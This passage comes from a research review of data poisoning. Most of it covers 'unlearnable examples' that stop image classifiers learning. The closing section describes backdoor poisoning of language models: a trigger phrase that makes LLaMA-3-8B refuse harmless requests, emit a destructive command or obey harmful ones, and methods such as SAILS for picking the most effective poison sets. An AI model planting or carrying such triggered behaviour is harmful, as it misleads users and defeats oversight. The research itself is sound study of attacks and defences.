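| Transferable Poisoning | 9% | 31% | 33% | 17% | 28% |

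A victim can try several algorithms and keep the best model, provided it has some clean labelled pictures to test them on. The proper score for a poison is therefore the highest accuracy any competitive algorithm reaches on the poisoned data, and its maker should solve

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{A}\;\mathrm{Acc}\big(A(D_\delta)\big),$$

where $D_\delta$ is the poisoned dataset, $A$ is the victim's training algorithm and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy on clean test images. An average can mislead. Targeted adversarial poisoning averages 34% over the five algorithms, but a victim who chooses SimCLR gets 60%. By the worst-case score, Contrastive Poisoning and error-minimising noise offer almost no protection, at 95% and 88%.

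The second row also shows that ignoring labels can't be the whole reason error-minimising noise fails. Supervised contrastive learning uses every label and still reaches 87%, while FixMatch uses only 4,000 of them and stays at 32%.

Liu and colleagues point to the frequency of the perturbations. A low-frequency perturbation changes slowly across the image, like a faint tint over one corner, while a high-frequency one varies from pixel to pixel. Error-minimising noise is mostly low-frequency and easy to separate by class. Targeted adversarial poisons and Contrastive Poisoning are both high-frequency, although they attack different learners. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* mixes the two types, and Liu and colleagues think that each weakens the other within the limited pixel budget.

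Their own method, Transferable Poisoning, therefore combines the two high-frequency attacks. It keeps a supervised network $\theta_0$, already trained on clean data, and trains a second network $\phi$ by SimCLR on the poisoned images as they change. The perturbation moves along gradients from each in turn:

$$\delta_i\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big[\delta_i-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta_i}\ell(f_{\theta_0}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i+1)\big],$$

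$$\delta_i\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big[\delta_i-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta_i}L_{\mathrm{CL}}(\phi;\,x+\delta)\big].$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is the contrastive loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps the perturbation within the pixel limit. On CIFAR-10 each round takes one step of the first kind and five of the second, because contrastive learning is harder to poison. The best of the five algorithms reached 33% accuracy, compared with 60% under the strongest earlier poison. On CIFAR-100 the best reached 18%, down from 76% on clean data.

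Alternating the gradients worked much better than making the two poisons separately. When Liu and colleagues added two separately made perturbations and clipped the sum to the allowed limit, FixMatch still reached 95% accuracy. Taking five contrastive steps per round instead of one strengthened the poison against SimSiam, lowering its accuracy from 42% to 17%, but weakened it against supervised contrastive learning, whose accuracy rose from 19% to 31%.

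The worst-case score reflects only the algorithms tested. Wang, Zhu and Gao retested Transferable Poisoning and added MoCo and BYOL to the algorithms. Liu and colleagues later revised the attack and tested it on these two as well. The next table uses Liu and colleagues' results for the revised attack and Wang, Zhu and Gao's results for the rest.

| Poison | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
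|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 91% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Targeted adversarial | 10% | 48% | 54% | 53% | 51% |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made with SimCLR | 95% | 39% | 69% | 80% | 29% |
| Transferable Poisoning, 2023 | 15% | 31% | 54% | 62% | 31% |
| Transferable Poisoning, revised | 37% | 35% | 31% | 39% | 16% |
| Augmented adversarial, untargeted | 30% | 32% | 23% | 36% | 34% |

A model trained with BYOL on data poisoned by the 2023 attack would have reached 62% accuracy, nearly twice the original worst case. The revised attack closes most of that gap. Its worst case across six algorithms is 42%, with supervised contrastive learning. However, it is weaker against ordinary supervised training, which now reaches 37%, up from 9% with the first version. The revised attack also takes 15.6 hours to generate for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.2 hours for error-minimising noise.

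The last row of the table comes from a method that needs less computation. Wang, Zhu and Gao noticed that when they trained a supervised network with the strong augmentations used in contrastive learning, its contrastive loss fell along with its classification loss. They therefore made ordinary supervised poisons with those augmentations, without a contrastive learner. The untargeted adversarial version had the lowest worst case of any poison in their comparison on CIFAR-10.

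They also varied the augmentations one at a time, which gives the best evidence for the role of frequency. For error-minimising noise, adding strong greyscale conversion when making the poison lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 84% to 59%, whereas stronger cropping alone raised it to 89%. For targeted adversarial poisons, which are already high-frequency, greyscale made no difference and cropping helped. Greyscale conversion removes much of a low-frequency colour pattern, so a poison made this way has to use a finer one. However, fine patterns are vulnerable to blurring, and blurring the training images restored contrastive learning to 80% on the revised Transferable Poisoning.

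### Why adversarial training removes the noise

Adversarial training is meant to make a network robust to small malicious changes in its inputs. Before each training step, the program searches for the change $\eta_i$ that raises the loss most within a training budget $\varepsilon_t$:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_t}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

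Error-minimising noise lowers the loss, and the inner search pushes it back up. If the training budget is at least as large as the poison's, the search can even choose $\eta_i=-\delta_i$, which restores the clean picture. The worst loss it can find is then at least the loss on the clean picture, so

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_t}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),y_i\big)\qquad\text{whenever }\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_t.$$

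A network that achieves a low adversarial loss must therefore also do well on the clean training images, even though it never sees them. The inequality doesn't guarantee full recovery, because the network may not reach a very low adversarial loss.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) introduces ADVIN, a poison designed to survive adversarial training. The paper starts from the idea that ordinary networks rely heavily on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Adversarial training discards these features, along with any poison built from them.

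Three changes to targeted adversarial poisoning reduced the victim's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on maliciously altered test images. The first was to replace the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one, so that the poison would contain robust features. This cut robust accuracy from about 50% to 30%, while poisons from an ordinary surrogate did almost nothing. The second was to give every picture of a class the same wrong target class. Random targets failed, as did choosing the least likely or most easily confused class for each picture, because the victim then had no consistent false rule to learn. The third was to start the surrogate from random weights and alternate between adversarially training it on the poisoned images with the shifted labels and updating the poison. This lowered robust accuracy from 31% to 0.6%.

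The first change, adversarial training of the surrogate, may matter less than they suggest. In another test they kept the alternation but trained the surrogate in the ordinary way, and the victim's robust accuracy still fell by about 46 percentage points. Training the surrogate adversarially increased that drop by only 5 points, though it increased the drop in accuracy on normal images by 13 points.

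On CIFAR-10, ADVIN lowered the adversarially trained victim's accuracy on normal test images from 85% to 57%, and its robust accuracy from 52% to 0.6%. It also lowered accuracy under ordinary supervised training, the easier target, from 95% to 13%. At 57% accuracy, the data is far from unlearnable for the adversarially trained victim, and ADVIN mainly destroys the robustness that adversarial training is supposed to provide. The result held for two other forms of adversarial training, and for a ResNet-34 and a MobileNet-v2. It was weaker for a VGG-11, which kept 67% accuracy on normal images.

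ADVIN also has a much larger pixel budget than usual, 32/255, while the victim trained with 8/255, so the inequality above doesn't apply. When Wang, Wang and Wang raised the training budget to 16/255, accuracy on normal images was 67.4% with the poison and 67.9% without it. But training with so large a budget lowers accuracy from 85% to 68% even when the training data is clean.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured how the perturbation budget used in training affects poisons limited to the usual 8/255. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* introduces robust error minimisation, which adds the inner search of adversarial training to Huang, Ma and colleagues' objective. ENTF is another poison aimed at adversarial training, and MI-UE is Zhu, Miao and colleagues' own method. Budgets are in units of 1/255.

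| Poison | Ordinary training | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 6 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Error-minimising | 24% | 53% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Robust error-minimising | 23% | 31% | 39% | 82% | 86% |
| ENTF | 92% | 81% | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| MI-UE | 10% | 17% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Robust error minimisation works against adversarial training until the training's perturbation budget exceeds half the poison's, and then it fails abruptly. A claim that a poison "survives adversarial training" is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives both budgets. ENTF works against adversarial training but barely affects ordinary training, so a poison that works against the algorithm that is harder to poison may not work against the easier one.

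MI-UE is the only poison in the table with a substantial effect at every budget up to 6. It pulls together the features of poisoned images in the same class and pushes different classes apart. Its surrogate is not adversarially trained. But compressing the training images as low-quality JPEGs restores accuracy to 81%.

### Does covering two algorithms cover a third?

Transferable Poisoning suggests that a poison optimised for two algorithms may also work on a third. In the best example, a poison optimised using only supervised learning and SimCLR reduced SimSiam's accuracy to 17%, lower than either component attack did alone (57% and 29%).

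The other results give this idea less support. Supervised contrastive learning and FixMatch also did badly on Transferable Poisoning, but targeted adversarial poisoning alone hurt them more. In Wang, Zhu and Gao's retest, the combined attack did no better against MoCo than its adversarial component alone, and it was 9 points worse against BYOL. Liu and colleagues also alternated contrastive steps with error-minimising ones, and FixMatch reached 95% accuracy, compared with 32% on error-minimising noise alone. Adding a second algorithm can therefore make a poison fail against a learner that it worked against before.

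Poisons tend to transfer even less well to algorithms that differ more from the one they were designed for. Adversarial training restored accuracy to about 84% on data poisoned with the revised Transferable Poisoning. Robust error-minimising noise works against ordinary training and against adversarial training with a small budget, but leaves SimCLR at 87% accuracy. The 87% figure comes from *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine poisons on all three kinds of learning. The table gives some of its results on CIFAR-10, with an adversarial training budget of 4/255.

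| Poison | Supervised | SimCLR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Error-minimising | 33% | 88% | 89% |
| Robust error-minimising | 19% | 87% | 34% |
| Adversarial | 12% | 76% | 86% |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| One-pixel | 27% | 88% | 20% |
| Class-wise blur | 22% | 67% | 49% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10% | 43% | 32% |

The SimCLR figures for Contrastive Poisoning and adversarial poisons are much higher here than in the earlier tables. Huang, Styborski and colleagues follow the Contrastive Poisoning paper's protocol, which Wang, Zhu and Gao say trains the final linear classifier on clean images. Wang, Zhu and Gao train theirs on poisoned images, which probably explains much of the difference.

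The two poisons that did best across all three columns use no surrogate network. The class-wise blur passes all pictures of a class through the same random filter, which slightly blurs and shifts them. Imperfect restoration adds a second filter for each class, fitted to sharpen the blurred pictures as well as one small filter can, which leaves fine patterns specific to that class. A filter acts on the whole picture, so cropping, flipping and colour changes don't remove its effect. The changes can also exceed the 8/255 limit, which makes other poisons easy for adversarial training to cancel. The one-pixel poison, which can change a single pixel by any amount, survives adversarial training in a similar way but has almost no effect on SimCLR.

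Whether a poison survives a new algorithm seems to depend less on how many algorithms its maker used than on whether the new one removes the perturbation. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test. Its poison, DUNE, combines ordinary pixel perturbations with a colour shift that is the same for every picture in a class, and uses five training checkpoints of a ResNet-18 as surrogates. With pixel perturbations alone, going from one surrogate to five lowered accuracy under ordinary training from 29% to 13%, but accuracy under adversarial training was still 78%. The colour shift alone held that accuracy to 42% with one surrogate and 29% with five. More surrogates helped against adversarial training only when the poison contained a perturbation that such training couldn't easily cancel.

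All these results assume that every training picture is poisoned. When Huang, Styborski and colleagues poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10 by imperfect restoration and left the rest clean, ordinary supervised training reached 86%, compared with 77% on the clean 20% alone. The other poisons in that test gave similar figures. ADVIN has the same limitation, since adversarial training on a mixture with 20% clean data reached 81%. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a noticeable drop in accuracy at every mixture tested, but for most poisons, a company that has some clean pictures of the same classes doesn't need to change its learning algorithm.

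## Do unlearnable examples survive pretrained or very different networks?

Unlearnable examples generally survive a change of architecture far better than a switch to pretrained weights. When seven other architectures train from scratch on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise made on a ResNet-18, they reach only 12% to 29% accuracy. But a ResNet-18 that starts from ImageNet weights reaches 62% on the same kind of noise. Most earlier tests did not reveal this weakness because they used victim models trained from scratch.

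### Pretrained victims

*When Priors Backfire* compares training on poisoned CIFAR-10 from scratch with fine-tuning every layer of networks pretrained on ImageNet. The surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. On clean data, the pretrained networks reached 84% to 88% accuracy. Each cell in the table gives test accuracy from scratch, then from pretrained weights.

| Poison | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-121 |
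|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16%, 62% | 13%, 58% | 17%, 81% | 15%, 63% |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | 11%, 83% | 12%, 86% | 13%, 88% | 18%, 86% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15%, 74% | 26%, 85% | 48%, 63% | 42%, 61% |
| Linearly separable noise | 14%, 54% | 16%, 65% | 17%, 56% | 17%, 63% |
| GUE | 13%, 23% | 13%, 71% | 24%, 46% | 14%, 72% |
| BAIT | 10%, 14% | 10%, 15% | 10%, 22% | 10%, 20% |

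GUE trains a separate network to generate the perturbations, and BAIT is the paper's own method. Among the older poisons, *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* was the strongest against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and the weakest against a pretrained one, where it lowered accuracy by about one point. Linearly separable noise, which gives each class a simple pattern, also failed. It needs no surrogate, so a mismatch between surrogate and victim can't fully explain the failures.

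To find the cause, the researchers replaced the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time, and its accuracy on poisoned data fell steadily. During training on error-minimising noise, the weights of a network trained from scratch barely moved, while those of a pretrained network moved about as far as on clean data. The pretrained network's test accuracy rose along with its training accuracy, so it was learning what the pictures showed. It already had useful features for recognising objects and could connect those to the labels instead of relying on the noise.

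How much pretraining helps may depend on the pretraining dataset. With error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49% after pretraining on CIFAR-100 but 28% after pretraining on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. With the noise on CIFAR-100, however, accuracy was higher after pretraining on SVHN (63%) than after pretraining on CIFAR-10 (34%). Similarity between the pretraining and poisoned datasets therefore doesn't reliably predict the result.

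### How BAIT overrules the picture

BAIT uses one perturbation $\delta^c$ for each class $c$. Let $x^i$ be a picture from class $i$, and let $j$ be a different class. The maker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x^i+\delta^j),\,j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,i\big).$$

The right-hand part trains the surrogate as a victim would, on correctly labeled pictures that each carry their own class's perturbation. The left-hand part then adds another class's perturbation to each picture and adjusts that perturbation until the surrogate outputs the other class.

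Suppose $i$ is "cat" and $j$ is "dog". Error-minimising noise succeeds on the surrogate if the surrogate labels a cat picture with the cat pattern as "cat". A pretrained surrogate can often do this from the picture alone, so the pattern need not affect the prediction much. BAIT requires the surrogate to label a cat picture with the dog pattern as "dog", which is possible only if the pattern affects the prediction more than the cat does. A victim model that later trains on dog pictures with the dog pattern can then rely on the pattern and learn little about dogs.

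The maker starts with the wrong class that the surrogate ranks as most likely, then uses random wrong classes, and finally the least likely one. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 24% accuracy when the maker used only the first stage, 21% with two stages and 14% with all three.

The objective matters much more than the surrogate's starting weights. Giving the older methods a pretrained surrogate lowered accuracy only from 62% to 60% for error-minimising noise and left it at 83% for *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*. The drop was larger for robust error minimisation, from 74% to 56%. With a randomly initialised surrogate, BAIT still held a pretrained ResNet-18 to 23% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 21% when the surrogate was pretrained.

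BAIT does not solve the problem of partly clean data. With 90% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the pretrained victim model reached 72% accuracy, slightly more than the 68% it reached when trained on the clean 10% alone.

### Pretrained transformers

The researchers also made perturbations on a ResNet-18 and tested them on four other pretrained convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-11, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet) and three pretrained vision transformers (Tiny-ViT, Swin Transformer Tiny and ViT-B/16). BAIT outperformed the older methods by a clear margin, but the transformers were generally more resistant to poisoning. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* left accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10, and GUE left it above 80% on CIFAR-100. The researchers attribute this resistance to the transformers' richer pretrained features.

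These two failures are weak evidence about transfer between architectures, because both poisons had already failed on the pretrained ResNet-18. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 84% with clean data to 83%, and GUE lowered its CIFAR-100 accuracy only from 56% to 54%. The accuracy on transformers may be higher mostly because the transformers were better classifiers.

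### Freezing layers to find where the effect is lost

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* loaded pretrained weights into a ResNet-18, froze one or two of its four main blocks of layers, and trained the rest on poisoned CIFAR-10. The table compares some of these results with training from scratch. NTGA generates its noise using a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks learn, while autoregressive noise comes from a formula that needs no surrogate model.

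| Poison | From scratch | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Error-minimising | 18% | 43% | 65% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| NTGA | 12% | 15% | 67% |
| Autoregressive | 14% | 12% | 79% |

Freezing both of the first two blocks weakened each poison the most. For autoregressive noise, accuracy was 34% with only the first block frozen and 15% with only the second frozen, so the network could still learn the noise if either block was free to change. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) had already reported that networks first learn from both the picture and the noise, then only from the noise, and that guiding the early layers towards the picture's content helps prevent this shift.

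The middle column suggests that pretrained weights alone do not defeat every poison. In that column, the first two blocks started from pretrained weights but could change, and NTGA and autoregressive noise kept nearly all their effect. The early layers may also have to stay close to their pretrained state. *When Priors Backfire* fine-tuned all layers with a step size of 0.001, which may have preserved the early layers much as freezing would. Its 84% accuracy on clean data, about ten points below a typical ResNet-18 trained from scratch, would be consistent with small changes to the weights. An experiment that varied only the step size would test this explanation.

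GUE gives some further support. In *When Priors Backfire*, freezing the first block sharply reduced GUE's effect. The other study froze that block and the layer before it, and a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 55% accuracy on GUE's data, compared with 23% when all layers trained. But robust error-minimising noise showed the opposite pattern, with 50% accuracy under partial freezing and 74% under full fine-tuning, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

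*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* explains the effect of freezing as filtering. If $\Phi(x)$ is a layer's output for a picture, the perturbation's relative effect on that layer is

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|}{\|\Phi(x)\|}.$$

This ratio grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch on the poison but stayed small in pretrained networks with frozen early layers. Their early features for clean and poisoned pictures had a cosine similarity above 0.98, so little of the noise reached the layers that were still learning. The researchers argue that early layers trained on natural images respond mainly to low frequencies, while the noise is relatively strong at middle and high frequencies.

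They tested this by adding classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, so that those layers would represent the picture's content more strongly. Accuracy on error-minimising noise rose from 58% to 72%, and to 81% with the strongest version. This is good evidence that the early layers matter, but weaker evidence for filtering by frequency, since the extra classifiers could also have made the features more useful in other ways.

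Generating the noise with pretrained weights helped mainly when the victim started from the same weights. One set of perturbations held a partly frozen ResNet-18 to 28% accuracy when it started from the ImageNet weights used to generate them, but accuracy was 45% or more when it started from other pretrained weights. A surrogate with exactly the victim's architecture can therefore still produce noise that transfers poorly.

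The paper's own method, SSC, keeps the surrogate's early features statistically similar to those of clean images, so that the noise can pass through the early layers and act deeper in the network. Perturbations made on a ResNet-18 limited four pretrained, partly frozen networks to 28–42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 37–51% for the best older method on each network. SSC is still much weaker here than against networks trained from scratch, where it reduces accuracy to 12%. The comparison did not include BAIT.

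### Other architectures, with and without a filter

A low-pass filter removes fine detail from an image and keeps the broad shapes. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found that this simple step undoes much of the protection of several older poisons. Their own method trains a perturbation generator while removing a random band of frequencies at each step:

$$T(x+\delta)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\odot\mathcal{F}(x+\delta)\big).$$

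Here $\mathcal{F}$ converts the image into frequencies, and $M$ sets one band to zero. The perturbation must keep the surrogate's training loss low using the remaining frequencies, so it can't depend on any one band. Another term rewards spreading the noise across the spectrum, and a third links its low-frequency and high-frequency parts.

The first *FUSE* table shows the accuracy of different architectures on CIFAR-10 poisoned with a ResNet-18 surrogate, without filtering. ViT and Swin-T are transformers, ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor attention layers. PUE is a method with a mathematical bound on the victim's accuracy.

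| Poison | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | ConvNeXt | MLP-Mixer | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18% | 29% | 19% | 24% | 15% | 12% | 24% |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | 13% | 26% | 17% | 26% | 15% | 16% | 50% |
| GUE | 13% | 14% | 14% | 17% | 24% | 25% | 19% |
| PUE | 13% | 28% | 14% | 20% | 13% | 13% | 34% |
| FUSE | 11% | 12% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 16% |

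These victims appear to have trained from scratch, since the ViT reached only 72% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 in the main experiments. In this setting, noise from a convolutional surrogate usually works on transformers too. The clearest exception is *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, which left Swin-T at 50% accuracy. Using the victim's own architecture as the surrogate isn't always better. Error-minimising noise made on the ViT left it at 30%, compared with 24% for noise made on ResNet-18.

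The next table gives accuracy without the filter, then with it. In these tests, Cai and colleagues used the victim's own architecture as the surrogate.

| Poison | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95%, 90% | 95%, 85% | 72%, 66% |
| Error-minimising | 16%, 24% | 29%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Linearly separable noise | 14%, 54% | 17%, 57% | 16%, 52% |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | 10%, 52% | 17%, 75% | 15%, 61% |
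| GUE | 13%, 42% | 14%, 45% | 13%, 45% |
| FUSE | 9%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |

For three of the older poisons, filtering the training images helped the victim much more than most changes of architecture did. A developer with data poisoned in one of these ways would gain more from blurring the images than from switching from a ResNet to a transformer.

Error-minimising noise is the exception. On CIFAR-10 it loses little of its effect under the filter, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that it is mostly low-frequency, but it still fails on a pretrained ResNet-18. Something other than the loss of high frequencies, such as the ready-made features that *When Priors Backfire* describes, must contribute to that failure.

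One FUSE result also needs confirmation. Cai and colleagues report 11% accuracy under adversarial training, where training on clean data gives 85%. An accuracy of 85% is typical of a training budget of 8/255, which would be large enough to cancel FUSE's noise completely. The victim model may have failed to fit the adversarial examples, or the budget may have been smaller.

### Does architectural distance predict the loss?

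Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffUE* that unlearnable examples become less effective the more the victim network differs from the surrogate, because the two networks represent images differently. They generated noise using a ResNet-18 and report that it transferred better to ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, than to VGG-16.

DiffUE changes an image's content code instead of its pixels. This code is a set of 512 numbers that a diffusion autoencoder, a type of image generator, uses to summarise the image. The autoencoder can rebuild the image from these numbers and a second code for fine detail. DiffUE adjusts the 512 numbers to minimise the surrogate's training loss, which produces changes such as slightly different lighting or tone.

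On CIFAR-10, switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for DiffUE and from 65% to 71% for robust error-minimising noise. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 5% to 9% for DiffUE, but from 32% to 63% for robust error-minimising noise. The ResNet-18 figures are identical to the paper's results for adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, so the transfer test seems to combine a new architecture with adversarial training, which already weakens most noise. A poison that barely works under adversarial training may fail after another small change.

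The *FUSE* results don't support a general rule linking how well a poison transfers to how different the two networks are, because transfer also depends on the poison. MLP-Mixer is much less like a ResNet than VGG-11 is, yet error-minimising noise worked best on MLP-Mixer and worst on VGG-11. With GUE, MLP-Mixer was the most resistant of the seven networks and VGG-11 was among the least resistant.

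### Making the data hard for any learner

A poison that did not depend on the learner would avoid these problems. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to achieve this by raising the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier could have on a given distribution of data:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big].$$

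If 70% of pictures that look exactly like $x$ are cats and 30% are dogs, even the best classifier will misclassify 30% of them.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them from similar training examples:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[y_j=c]\,s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)},$$

where $s$ measures similarity. They then move each picture, within the usual 8/255 limit, in the direction that raises the estimated error. On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 6% to 25%. The table gives accuracy for victims trained entirely on clean or entirely on perturbed pictures.

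| Victim | Clean | Perturbed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 28% | 67 |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | 30% | 65 |
| VGG-19 | 92% | 18% | 74 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95% | 26% | 69 |
| MobileNet v2 | 93% | 31% | 63 |

The effect is fairly even across the five architectures, but the theory doesn't show that it is independent of the learner. For colour images, Zhang and colleagues measure similarity in the features of a ResNet-18, so the method still relies on a surrogate model. They guarantee that the estimated error won't fall, but the estimate depends on those features. The true Bayes error of the perturbed pictures must be low if people can still recognise them, because a person's visual system is one possible classifier. The estimate also doesn't explain the size of the drop, because an error of 25% would allow 75% accuracy on the perturbed data, far more than the victim models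 achieved on clean test pictures.

All five victim networks are convolutional, and the paper reports no tests on pretrained weights. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 74.5%, so how the victim is trained still matters a great deal. Unusually, the perturbed data also reduced accuracy when mixed with clean data. A victim trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91%, but adding the other half in perturbed form lowered its accuracy to 70%. Adding that half with Huang and colleagues' noise instead raised accuracy to 93%.

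### Small surrogates and large victims

Nearly all the transfer tests here use noise made on a ResNet-18 against other networks, so they give little evidence about noise made on a transformer and used against a convolutional network. Most also use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Most of the larger tests use only Tiny ImageNet or 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In one of these, BAIT perturbations made on CIFAR-10 limited a pretrained ResNet-18 to 24% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes it had not seen in pretraining, compared with 38% to 59% for older methods.

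Cai and colleagues tested one much more extensively pretrained victim, the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. Before fine-tuning, it classified 79% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. They froze most of the encoder and fine-tuned the rest, which raised accuracy to 91% when the training data was clean and 86% when it was poisoned by FUSE. CLIP still gained seven points from pictures that would have left a ResNet-18 trained from scratch guessing at random. Each of the older poisons lowered CLIP's fine-tuned accuracy by less than one point compared with clean data.

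*The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large vision-language models such as LLaVA may resist existing unlearnable examples because of their extensive training and larger capacity. The CLIP result is consistent with this, but the frozen layers could explain it without any contribution from the model's size.

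## Do poisons chosen on one language model work on others?

A few training examples that openly demonstrate an unwanted behaviour can affect many language models. An attacker can make such a poison much stronger by choosing the examples that work best on one model, but most of that extra strength seems to disappear on other models.

Infusion's weaker results on language models suggest that text is harder to optimise than images. A simpler approach is to choose which examples to poison, without optimising their text.

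### Same trigger, same poison count, different results

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, measured how much this choice matters. They added a fixed trigger phrase to ordinary requests and replaced the answers with a fixed unwanted one. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, on clean examples plus a few of these pairs. They tried to teach it three behaviours: refusing harmless requests, answering with a destructive computer command, and agreeing to harmful requests.

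With the model, clean data, trigger, behaviour and number of poisons all fixed, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which requests were poisoned. These poisons were content-based, and the sets for a given behaviour differed only in their requests, since they all contained the same trigger and unwanted answer.

Most backdoor tests use randomly chosen poisoned examples. In a small version of the refusal test, with four poisoned examples and 200 clean ones, random sets succeeded 4% of the time on average, and 82% of the sets never worked. A developer who tried a few random sets would probably conclude that the model was safe from this attack.

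Testing every set is impossible because there are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples from 900, and each test requires fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning took about 3 minutes at small scale and 40 minutes at full scale on a single high-end processor.

### Why adding up influence scores fails

The usual shortcut is to give each candidate example an influence score, an estimate of how much it would help the attack, and then take the examples with the highest scores. This treats the strength of a set as the sum of its members' scores. Muhamed and colleagues break the true strength of a set $S$ down into separate effects, which amounts to

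$$R(S)=R_0+\sum_{i\in S} a_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} b_{ij}+\cdots.$$

Here $R_0$ is a constant, $a_i$ is the individual effect of example $i$, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having $i$ and $j$ together, which is negative if the two examples are redundant and positive if they complement each other. Adding up scores ignores every $b_{ij}$, so it can fail even if each individual score is perfect.

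An attacker who picks the examples with the highest individual scores can miss the most effective combination. Suppose two examples of type A have an effect of 1 each, and two of type B have an effect of 0.9 each but add a further 1 when used together. Picking the two highest scores selects both A examples, for a total effect of 2, but the two B examples would have given 2.8. Muhamed and colleagues prove that the loss from choosing examples by their individual scores can be arbitrarily large in theory, although a real attack success rate can't exceed 100%.

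They found strong interactions between examples. In the small refusal test, they built a set one example at a time, fine-tuning the model with each possible addition and keeping the best. Success was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached 49% together, and four copies of the single best example reached 0%.

The individual scores were also inaccurate. TRAK, a common method related to influence functions, compresses each example's gradient and combines it with an estimate of the training loss's curvature. Its ranking of single examples correlated with their measured effects at 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for the command and −0.17 for compliance with harmful requests. Better influence estimates could reduce this error but would still leave out the interactions.

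Choosing poisons from a larger pool of candidates can weaken the attack. On SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates. The TRAK scores of the chosen sets went up, but attack success fell from 36% to 16%. A larger pool contains more strong examples, but also more whose scores are too high by mistake, and picking the top scores favours the overestimated ones.

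### A scorer for whole sets

Their alternative, SAILS, predicts the strength of a whole set of poisoned examples from its text. They first fine-tune the victim model separately on each of 500 random sets and record the triggered loss, which is low when the model gives the unwanted answer a high probability after the trigger. They then train DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict this loss from the combined text of the examples in a set.

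The trained scorer rates 500,000 new sets. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tune the victim on ten of them, mostly the highest-rated with a few random ones, and add the results to the scorer's training data before the next round. In the end they keep the set with the best measured result, so the scorer only has to get a strong set onto the shortlist. If its prediction is never wrong by more than $\eta$, and they test the highest-rated sets exactly, then

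$$R(S_{\text{best}})-R(S_{\text{chosen}})\le 2\eta,$$

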